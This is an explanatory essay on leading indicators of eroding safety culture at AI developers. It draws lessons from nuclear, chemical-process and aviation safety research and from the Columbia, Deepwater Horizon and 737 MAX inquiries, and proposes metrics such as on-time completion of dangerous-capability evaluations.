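# Leading indicators of eroding safety culture at AI developers

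## Safety culture, its erosion and the idea of an early warning

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or output. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Engineers, regulators and sociologists have since applied it to aviation, railways and medicine, and some researchers now apply it to AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety culture can erode for years without any visible failure because the accidents it guards against are rare. The practical question is which observable signs could reveal the erosion before an incident occurs.

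### Culture and climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in its report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The term spread before there was agreement on its meaning, and the panel defined it five years later in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition describes a mix of traits and attitudes, in both organizations and individuals, that puts safety issues first and ensures that they "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Management provides a framework of policy, money, clear responsibilities and independent review, within which staff stay alert and habitually ask questions. The panel expected every plant operator to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added pages of specific questions for organizations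 to ask themselves.

It also stated that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, which an observer can use to test the attitudes themselves. Every indicator in this field depends on that premise.

Many competing definitions have appeared since. *What is safety culture?*, from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, lists several and concludes that no universal one exists. INSAG later offered a plain version, "the way we do things around here", in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002). The definition at the head of this section is narrower because it concerns what happens when safety conflicts with other goals. Almost any organization puts safety first when there is no such conflict. One of INSAG's test questions from 2002 is also about this kind of conflict: when maintenance runs behind schedule, do people still follow the procedures,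 or do they start to take shortcuts?

Safety climate is what staff say about safety priorities at a given moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) sorts culture into layers and gives each its own methods: audits and observation for behaviour, surveys and interviews for conscious attitudes, and psychometric tests for beliefs that people may not know they hold. Climate belongs with the conscious attitudes. A survey can pick up a mood that passes within a month, whereas culture, according to the IAEA, changes slowly and often imperceptibly. Survey answers can also differ from behaviour, and the IAEA treats a large gap between them as a hint that some unspoken belief is involved. It says that no composite measure of safety culture exists and doubts that anyone will find one.

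### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts failures or harm that have already occurred. A leading indicator can show that a safeguard is weakening before harm occurs. A safeguard is any test, rule, review or technical barrier meant to prevent or limit harm. For a car, the number of past crashes is a lagging indicator, and the depth of tread on its tyres is a leading one. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a car skidding on a wet road and stopping in an empty lane. A deviation is a departure from a required procedure, such as the owner skipping a required inspection. It counts as a deviation whether someone approved it in advance or discovered it afterwards.

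Leading indicators are imperfect. A car with bald tyres can run for years on dry roads without crashing, and one with good tread can still have bad brakes. But a driver who waits for crashes to increase learns of the danger too late, and the rarer crashes are, the less their absence shows about safety. This is why chemical and oil companies have detailed guidance on how to build leading indicators. An AI developer with no catastrophe on its record may have excellent safeguards or may have been lucky, and the record alone is not enough to tell which.

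### Several safeguards, one organization

An AI developer typically puts several safeguards around a new model. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the model could help cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a frontier safety framework, the developer publishes which of these capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. An internal safety review weighs the results before release. A system card, also called a model card, publicly describes the testing, the risks and the safeguards. The developer controls all of these nominally separate checks. It employs the evaluators, writes the framework's thresholds and can rewrite them, picks the release date and edits the system card.

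Suppose a rival's release leads managers to bring a launch forward by two weeks. The evaluation team drops its slowest tests, and the reviewers get the results the night before they meet. The system card describes less testing, and an engineer who wants a delay must now request it from a company that has already announced a date. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single scheduling decision has weakened all of these safeguards, though no one chose to weaken them all.

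Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine a developer's practices as a whole instead of one model at a time. In their view, risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, and a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. When they wrote, in January 2026, developers could still substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments and what the assessors published.

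### How a culture erodes

The British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). The larger project behind his 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, covered 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years, according to Choo's *Organizational disasters* (2008). In Turner's sequence, an organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes what they missed, and the disaster follows immediately. After the rescue, the organization revises its beliefs.

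The journal retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out Turner's reasons why people miss warnings. Staff hold rigid assumptions, focus on a lesser problem that hides the greater one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information is scattered among too many people. Precautions fall out of date, so a breach no longer looks like one. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, shows the pattern in a firm with no physical plant to fail. According to Choo, internal auditors found in mid-1994 that one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, ran both the trading desk and the back office meant to check it. They recommended splitting the roles, and at least four senior executives saw the audit. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange sent two formal letters about a possible breach of its rules and about whether the unit could cover its trades, but nobody at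 the bank investigated. The bank still had not split the roles by February, when about $1 billion in unauthorized losses bankrupted it. If Turner is right, an observer should find warning signs like these in the files before a failure, such as unresolved audit findings, unanswered outside complaints, or a test anomaly that one team knows about and the next does not.

Turner's account leaves open why the discrepancies keep arising. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen traced them to ordinary pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) pictures work as moving within a space bounded by three limits: economic failure, a workload staff will not accept, and unsafe performance. Instructions never settle every detail, so people constantly try small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers push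 for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for the way that takes least effort to avoid overload. Both pressures bias the variations toward the limit of safe performance, so work migrates there although nobody is aiming for it.

The migration is hard to notice because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. A breach in one layer has no immediate visible effect, and one team's remaining safety margin depends on what other teams have done with theirs. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and the running of the ship had each economized within their own remit, and none of them could see the combined effect. He concluded that layered defences are likely to degrade systematically under lasting cost pressure. A campaign for safety culture can counter this pressure, but only for as long as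 the campaign continues.

Rasmussen's model predicts shrinking safety margins: less time for the same tests, fewer people for the same work, more shortcuts, and more reliance on other layers of protection to catch what one layer misses. It also predicts trouble when the push for safety weakens, for instance when safety specialists leave and nobody replaces them. Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to show people how close they were to the limit of safe operation, but this is hard to apply at AI developers. An engineer can calculate the load at which a ferry loses stability, but nobody has a comparable figure for the days of testing that a frontier model needs. At an AI developer, it is easier to see whether safety margins are shrinking or growing than to see how much margin remains.

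The American sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger gave the field the phrase "normalization of deviance", the process by which competent professionals come to accept repeated departures from the rules as normal when they cause no harm. When a result falls outside what the rules allow, staff examine it, judge the risk acceptable and carry on. If no harm follows, they use that outcome to justify the next decision. Eventually the departure becomes the baseline against which they judge larger ones. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the shuttle at temperatures below those its rockets were designed for. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from prevailing.

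This process can happen without anyone thinking they are breaking a rule. Ansell points out in *Disaster Incubation* that professional and managerial standards make the new assumptions seem legitimate, while barriers between departments hide contrary information. INSAG warned in its 2002 report that once staff work around a minor requirement, they can soon stop treating the vital ones as sacrosanct. The signs to expect are exceptions that managers repeatedly renew, limits that they widen to fit the latest result, and comparisons with last time instead of with the original rule. Because much of this happens with formal approval, it should leave records.

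### Easy to see afterwards

The main weakness of all three accounts is that they grew out of disasters that had already happened. Once the outcome is known, the warnings stand out from the other information people had at the time. Turner saw this danger and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. *Barry Turner* reproduces a passage in which Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), describes the problem as one of sampling, because investigators examine only the systems that failed and never those with the same features that did not.

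A sign that precedes most disasters can still be a poor predictor if it is also common in organizations that avoid them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 organizations in 1,000 are heading for a disaster, and that 9 of those 10 have a large backlog of safety repairs. Inquiries will find a backlog in nine disasters out of ten. But if half of the other 990 organizations also have one, then 504 organizations have a backlog and only 9 of them, fewer than 2 percent, are heading for a disaster.

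Broken rules are an especially poor clue on their own. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear control rooms, and that civil servants can stage a strike simply by following theirs exactly. So after an accident, an investigator will easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. A sign counts as a warning only if someone writes it down, along with the level that should cause alarm, before anyone knows the outcome. Someone also has to look for it in organizations that did not fail, or at least in the same organization's better years.

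### Culture is not a component

Kroll and colleagues worry instead about what organizations do once they decide they want a safety culture. Borrowing from the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate, but does not carry them out. A junior pilot can overrule a senior one only if the airline has already decided to accept the short-term loss. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or when colleagues took it for an exercise. An official critic without independence, information, protection or influence may give only the appearance of scrutiny.

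A developer can set up a hotline, a review board and a safety post within a month, so counting such measures is less informative than examining what the company did when safety would have required a sacrifice. Kroll and colleagues find a partial model in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features once a service has used up that allowance. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An observer with access could count the overrides. The arrangement suits a company whose outages cost it money, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that where safety conflicts with a firm's own interests, the pressure has to come from outside. Their case for applying lessons from past disasters to AI rests on analogy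 and selected examples, so it can suggest what to look for at an AI developer but cannot establish that a given sign predicts harm there.

The nuclear industry had its own list of symptoms. In the 1998 report, the IAEA's experts called a growing pile of unfinished corrective actions one of the most obvious signs of a weakening culture, and they suggested an index that combines how many are open with how long they have stayed open. They thought that a rise in requests for commercial confidentiality might be an early sign too. Together with the accounts of Turner, Rasmussen and Vaughan, that list suggests these candidates for an AI developer:

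- Staff surveys show falling confidence that safety comes first or that people can raise concerns.
- Staff report fewer near misses although the amount of risky work has not fallen.
- Managers grant more exceptions to safety procedures, or keep renewing the same ones, and audits find more unapproved deviations.
- Corrective actions stay open past their deadlines.
- Warnings from monitoring systems, staff or outsiders get no recorded response.
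- Leaders overrule safety objections before launches, particularly without written reasons.
- Safety staff resign or lose their jobs, and their posts stay empty.
- Evaluators get less time to test a model before its release.
- The developer loosens its frontier safety framework, or misses commitments it has made there.
- System cards arrive late or with less detail, and the developer claims confidentiality for more of its safety information.

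## How hazardous industries build leading indicators

Chemical plants and oil refineries have been developing early-warning measures for decades, and one accident prompted much of the current practice. On March 23, 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled with flammable liquid while staff were starting up a unit. Pressure-relief devices sent the hot liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the escaping liquid ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) from the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

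### A falling injury rate at Texas City

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety oversight and culture at its five US refineries. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) distinguished personal safety, which means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many. BP had reduced its injury rates, and the panel found that this improvement gave the company false confidence that its process safety was also acceptable.

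The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins used the official inquiries to show how far the two kinds of safety had diverged. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the refinery's recorded injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. In 2004 the rate improved so much that BP gave the whole workforce a bonus. Three people died at the site that year, two of them in process accidents, but the official injury rate excludes deaths.

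Meanwhile, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP counted them, but nobody's pay depended on the count. Half of the ordinary workforce bonus depended on cost-cutting and 10% on safety, which was measured by the injury rate.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with the share of chatbot answers that users report as offensive. That number is easy to collect and worth reducing, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

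### The British method, step by step

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had been working on indicators with the chemical industry since an earlier set of accidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland. This work led to *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide widely known as HSG254. Its starting point is that most safety systems deteriorate over time, and that managers who sincerely believed everything worked often learn otherwise only from a major accident.

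The guide's worked example is a company that stores liquid chemicals in two groups of 80 tanks and receives most of them by ship. The method has six steps:

1. The company appoints someone to lead the work and involves senior managers, who will have to act on the results.
2. It chooses a hazard and asks what could cause it. At the tank site, one hazard is a leak from a hose or pipe, and one cause is wear.
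3. It lists the controls against that cause, such as inspection and maintenance, and writes down what success would look like for each. It then chooses one lagging indicator that shows when a control has failed. For maintenance, this is the number of unexpected leaks from failed equipment.
4. It picks out the parts of each control that staff must get right every time or that tend to decay, and gives them one or two leading indicators. For maintenance, these are the share of safety-critical equipment that works to specification when tested and the share of repairs that staff finish on time. Each leading indicator gets a tolerance, the level at which a deviation goes to senior management.
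5. One person collects the figures and reports them on a single sheet, with the leading and lagging indicators for each control side by side.
6. Managers review the results routinely, and every few years they check whether the indicators and tolerances still fit the hazards.

HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance for a leading indicator, rather than the person who does the work. A maintenance supervisor who could choose the acceptable backlog would have a reason to choose a generous one. Lagging indicators don't need a tolerance because every failure requires an investigation.

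For the tank site, HSE chooses to measure how the equipment performed when inspected, and drops progress against the inspection schedule, which many companies track. Equipment performance is closer to the outcome that matters. For changes to the plant, HSE keeps the share that managers authorized before the work began, because later authorizations can show where haste is creating danger.

Comparing the two kinds of indicator can help show whether the problem lies in the maintenance programme or in what the company measures. If equipment keeps leaking despite timely repairs, the programme is probably ineffective. If repairs are late but nothing leaks, HSE suspects the company is measuring something too remote from the control that prevents leaks.

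### The American tiers

The CSB found that the refining and chemical industries had no effective shared indicators of process safety. In 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together. The current edition, API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-backed body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the same tiers. The examples below come from its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

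| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | A fire that costs the company at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, including near misses | A safety device that staff disabled without following the procedure for doing so |
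| 4 | Discipline in daily work and the health of management systems | Safety-critical inspections completed on time |

The upper tiers have standard definitions, so companies can compare themselves with one another. CCPS divides the number of Tier 1 events by total hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with 3 events in 2 million hours has a rate of 0.3. A separate severity score gives 1, 3, 9 or 27 points for each kind of consequence, so that a fatal explosion counts more than a small fire.

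Tier 4 measures are mostly simple fractions. For late corrective actions, a company divides the number past their deadline by the number currently due. For equipment, it can divide the time a plant ran with a failed safety-critical item by the plant's total running time. Unreviewed changes are harder to count because a skipped review leaves no review record. CCPS has auditors search maintenance orders and control-system records for changes that should have had a safety review, then calculate what share received one. An auditor at an AI developer could similarly compare the log of model deployments with the log of safety reviews.

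CCPS also illustrates why such discipline matters with a rough formula, in which risk is frequency times consequence, divided by the fraction of the time that people do the job correctly. If staff follow procedures only half the time, the risk doubles. CCPS acknowledges that the real relationship is more complex, since skipping one step might make no difference while skipping another might remove the last barrier against an accident.

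Even standard definitions can change, so anyone reading a trend needs to know whether the counting rules stayed the same. In 2021 CCPS and API moved spills of strong acids and similar corrosives to a lower category, because such spills had tended to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable material. CCPS warned that companies might then report fewer serious events even if they spilled just as much.

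API considers Tiers 1 and 2 of the standard suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at individual facilities. Outsiders therefore see mainly the lagging indicators, while the measures most likely to show early erosion stay inside the company. CCPS's reason for keeping Tiers 3 and 4 internal is that they are so specific to each plant that comparisons between plants would mislead.

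The industry also wrote the standard with less outside help than the CSB had wanted. Slides that Keim of the API presented to the CSB show that three unions, including the Steelworkers, withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009. The CSB noted in 2022 that the committee had also lacked regulators, environmental groups and community leaders, but accepted the standard as an adequate alternative to what it had asked for.

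### What counts as leading

Hopkins found that neither the Baker Panel nor HSE used the words "leading" and "lagging" consistently. The panel criticized BP for relying on lagging indicators, but Hopkins argued that the real problem with BP's injury rate was that it measured personal safety rather than process safety. Yet the panel wanted BP to adopt a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process injuries, which is itself a lagging indicator.

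HSE's guide is inconsistent about how to classify an alarm that fails a scheduled test. Under the guide's formal definition, the failure is a leading indicator because a routine check revealed it. But elsewhere the guide calls leading indicators measures of input and lagging indicators measures of outcome, and a failed alarm is an outcome. One of HSE's own lagging indicators counts alarms that fail "either in use or during testing". HSE also lists the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time as a leading indicator, although the formal definition does not cover it.

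Hopkins treats the label as secondary. He considers a measure useful if it shows how well the controls are working and counts events frequent enough to form a rate. Deaths can serve as an indicator for a whole country's mines, but a single refinery may go years without one, so its managers must count something more common, such as leaks. Hopkins would choose the events closest to an accident that still happen often enough to count. He considers failures in actual use the best evidence and would fall back on measures of safety activity when such failures are too rare.

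The paper started a debate in the journal *Safety Science*, which printed Hopkins's *Reply to comments* (2009) in the same volume. Regulators have since come close to Hopkins's view. In *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries*, an HSE presentation, Travers (2025) says the distinction causes confusion and getting the right information matters most. Still, there is a case for keeping some version of the distinction, because HSE's comparison between late repairs and leaking equipment works only if the company tracks its actions separately from their results, whatever it calls the two.

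### Do they predict accidents?

CCPS chose its leading indicators from the experience of many companies. This is weaker evidence than recording an indicator at many sites and checking whether those with bad readings later had more accidents. In AIChE's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, companies found measures of follow-up on corrective actions, the handling of deviations and managers' engagement most effective. These judgments are informed and could be right, but companies can find a measure effective because it is convenient or prompts good discussions, even if it doesn't predict accidents. CCPS's training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators for "leading value", which suggests that they should not take that value for granted.

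The rising leak count at Texas City fits the theory, but Texas City is one site, and people examined it because it exploded. *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries* (Whewell, 2012), written from the viewpoint of Britain's offshore regulator, states that no single indicator predicts a major accident, because several controls have to fail and the combination differs each time. It makes the weaker but more plausible claim that a record of many oil and gas leaks usually reveals poor control of risk.

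Major accidents are so rare that stronger claims are hard to test. Suppose that 50 plants with large repair backlogs each have a 2 percent chance of a major accident every year, and that 50 plants without backlogs each have a 1 percent chance. Over ten years, the first group would have about 10 accidents and the second about 5. But if backlogs made no difference, chance would still put 10 or more of those 15 accidents in the first group about 15 percent of the time. So even a decade of data from 100 plants might not be enough to establish a doubling of risk. It is easier to test whether Tier 4 measures predict Tier 3 events, which are more frequent, but the link to disasters would still be an assumption.

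### Somebody has to act

Whewell argued that indicators of either kind achieve nothing on their own and that their value depends on how boards and senior managers use them. He recalled that after a process accident killed two people, the head of a major oil company's British business presented steadily improving injury figures and admitted that they had shown no sign of the problem.

British inspectors began asking top managers to explain how they monitored major hazards, and expected boards to see that information as well as injury figures. They also compared companies' backlogs of safety-critical maintenance and put pressure on the worst companies, though the comparisons were rough because companies counted backlogs differently. The offshore industry later adopted the maintenance backlog as a common indicator, along with the number of faults that independent inspectors had found and that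 were still unresolved after a set time.

Pressure to improve a number can also make it less reliable. Travers warns that targets push people to appear to succeed, which can lead them to manipulate or dispute the data. Whewell advised suspicion of any dashboard where every light is green and wanted companies to reward staff who report bad news. The Baker Panel recommended tying a significant part of managers' pay to process safety. Hopkins agreed in principle but saw a particular danger in tying pay to safety activity. Understating the number of failed valves requires a lie, but a manager can train more people by shortening the course, or close more corrective actions by doing each one less thoroughly, without feeling dishonest.

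### An illustrative pair for an AI developer

HSE says other enterprises that need high assurance about their controls can use its model. The example here applies it to an imaginary AI developer, and all the numbers are invented.

The hazard is that the developer releases a model that can help someone carry out a major cyberattack but lacks adequate safeguards. One control is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which succeeds if evaluators discover any such ability before anyone decides to release the model.

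The leading indicator is the share of planned evaluations that evaluators finish before the release decision. The plan contains 40 evaluations, 12 of which test for capabilities named in the developer's frontier safety framework. The board's safety committee sets the tolerance at all 12 of those and at least 90 percent of the other 28. On the day of the decision, evaluators have finished 37 of the 40, or about 93 percent, but one of the 12 is unfinished, so the result is out of tolerance. The head of evaluations must tell the chief executive and the committee that day. The chief executive then either delays the release or signs an exception that names the unfinished test, gives the reason and sets a date for completing it.

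The lagging indicator is the number of serious problems that the evaluations should have caught but that came to light only after release. "Serious" needs a definition in advance, such as any problem that would have changed the release decision or the safeguards. The tolerance is zero, so after each one the chief executive decides at once whether to restrict the model, and someone outside the evaluation team has 30 days to explain to the committee why the tests missed it.

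The completion rate would be easy to game. If a product manager removes three unfinished tests from the plan, 37 out of 40 becomes 37 out of 37. The developer should finalize the plan before it sets a launch date and count any test removed later as unfinished. Evaluators could also raise the rate by spending less time on each test. HSE's limit of two leading indicators leaves room for a check on quality. Staff from another team would rerun five of the finished evaluations with more time and effort, and if any rerun shows a dangerous capability that the original missed, the result would go to the committee. Like testing an alarm, the reruns check whether the evaluations work, whereas the completion rate only shows that they were carried out.

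### Where the method fits AI badly

HSE assumes that a company already has suitable controls and needs to know whether they still work. An AI developer cannot assume that its evaluations are suitable, because it can finish every test on time and still miss what the model can do.

The technology also changes faster than the method allows for. HSE suggests reviewing the indicators every few years, or when a company introduces a new high-risk process. At an AI developer, each major model may bring new abilities that need new tests. A completion rate of 95 percent in two consecutive years may therefore refer to quite different sets of evaluations. When a developer changes its tests, it could report one release under both the old and the new plan, so that readers don't mistake a change of definition for a change in performance.

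AI developers also have few comparable events to count. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, enough to show a trend. A developer with five major releases a year has five test completion rates, and a single low one might reflect a software fault in the testing system. Its lagging count may be zero because nothing went wrong or because nobody has yet noticed the misuse, which can take place on computers the developer never sees. This undermines one of HSE's diagnostic rules, that a refinery with late repairs but no leaks may be tracking the wrong repairs. A developer that skips tests and hears of no harm cannot safely conclude that those tests were unnecessary.

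Hopkins's advice for rare events is to count something more frequent. An AI developer could count corrective actions, access exceptions and disabled monitoring alerts, of which it may handle hundreds between two releases. The share of corrective actions past their deadline is probably the easiest refinery measure to transfer. It compares the company with deadlines it set itself, and it means the same thing after the model changes, as long as managers do not quietly move the deadlines.

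## What inquiries found before Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

Hazardous industries build their indicators from small, frequent events. Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster, using e-mails, minutes and testimony that outsiders don't normally see. Three American inquiries are especially useful because investigators could date most of the warnings they found. They cover the break-up of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

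### Columbia

Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning from orbit, killing its seven crew members. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and breached the heat shield on the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members and about 120 investigators, and its inquiry lasted nearly seven months, according to its *Report Synopsis*. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

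NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris. Debris came off on the first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. In June 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the point where the shuttle joins the tank. The piece that later hit Columbia came from the same place. NASA logged the 1983 loss as an in-flight anomaly, which meant staff had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. They closed the case after repairing the tiles but did not deal with the foam.

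After foam broke off again in June 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted flight risk, while another said foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers came to treat these judgments as much the same, although an accepted risk is still a danger. The Board described this history using Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance."

In October 2002 the bipod ramp shed foam again and dented part of a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging the loss as an anomaly. Managers declined, for the first time after a known foam loss from that spot, and assigned an "action" to find the cause. Its deadline fell after the next launch, and managers later moved it past Columbia's launch too. Because the rules did not require reviewers to discuss an open action, the documents for Columbia's readiness review did not mention the October foam loss.

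The argument for continuing to fly was that foam had never done serious damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the bipod ramp. Three harmless losses are weak evidence, because even if one loss in five destroyed a shuttle, three in a row would do no harm about half the time. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam on a given flight. When the Board had NASA recheck its images, they showed that the ramp had shed foam on about 10 percent of flights.

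Managers had a reason to keep flying. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, to regain the trust of the White House and Congress after overspending heavily on the station. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Staff saved days by cutting tests, running tasks in parallel and planning to work through holidays, but managers still expected to be one or two months late. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure. Workers disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported them.

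Staff cuts had begun much earlier. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 to 17,462, and shuttle staff at headquarters fell from 120 to 12. In 1995 NASA's outside safety panel warned of complacency, and José Garcia, a senior engineer, wrote to President Clinton that removing duplicate checks was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, the head of the shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned over a reorganization that restored the management structure from before Challenger. In March 2000 a review team warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". NASA stopped the cuts that year and began hiring, but it later reduced its five-year plan for shuttle upgrades by a third.

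Those warnings did not concern foam, but a 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback examined a related risk, debris damage to the shuttle's tiles. It estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it.

The last warnings came during the flight. Engineers noticed the foam strike the day after launch, and they and their colleagues made three requests for military images of the wing. On January 22 the chair of the mission management team had the effort stopped, within 90 minutes of the formal approach to the military. She had asked several managers whether they needed images, but not the engineers analysing the strike. She also believed that nobody could repair any damage. A day earlier she had written to her superior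 that the case for flying after the October foam loss "was lousy then and still is", but her concern was the next launch. In 1988, by contrast, NASA had the crew of Atlantis inspect their shuttle by camera soon after a debris strike.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died, and about five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) ran a separate investigation.

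In September 2009, BP's auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the rig, which would take more than 3,500 hours of work. The rig moved to the Macondo well a few months later. By April 2010, the well was about six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. The backlog is better evidence of the rig's condition than of how the blowout started, which was when cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas.

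Two near misses more closely resembled what later went wrong. The CSB (2012), in preliminary findings presented at a hearing, described one in December 2009 on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. The crew trusted a barrier that had passed its test and responded late as oil and gas entered the well, and mud and gas reached the rig floor. Nothing ignited, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the well, closed in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not fully share them outside the North Sea.

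On March 8, 2010, oil and gas entered the Macondo well, and the crew took 33 minutes to notice. BP considered this slow but formally investigated only the geology, and Transocean held no formal investigation. All but one of the people involved in the March response were on duty when the well blew out 43 days later.

In the final week, BP changed its plan for closing up the well five times. The CSB had received no document showing a formal risk assessment for any of these changes. Three days before the explosion, BP's manager for the well wrote to his superior that, after so many last-minute changes, the company's supervisors on the rig felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". The University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011) recounts that the National Commission also criticized late changes to the well's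 design and found that engineers had not adequately reviewed the cement mixture.

The final check on the cement was a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the well and watches whether anything flows in. Neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for the test or set criteria for passing it. The crew ran it several times in different ways and got abnormal readings. One member proposed a novel explanation, the others accepted it, and they declared the test a success. The National Academies found that the decision to go ahead despite repeated signs that the cement had failed precipitated the accident.

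Meanwhile, the safety figures that executives watched looked excellent. On the day of the blowout, senior visitors from BP and Transocean were aboard to celebrate seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The government regulator had given BP nine safety awards and Transocean six, and BP was a finalist for another. As at Texas City, the praise was for personal safety. Transocean's 2004 hazard assessment of the rig had made 27 recommendations, none of which concerned a blowout.

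The Commission found that many of the companies' risky decisions clearly saved them time and money, whether or not that was their purpose. An observer looking for indicators could have recorded the delay and the five changes without knowing anyone's motive.

### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports. Both times, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out what Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft,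 had known. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so its choice of quotations deserves some caution, but that choice does not affect the dates of the documents it cites.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to keep anything that looked new out of the manuals. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might make certification and training more demanding. In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.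 It was vulnerable, and Boeing did not change the design before the crashes.

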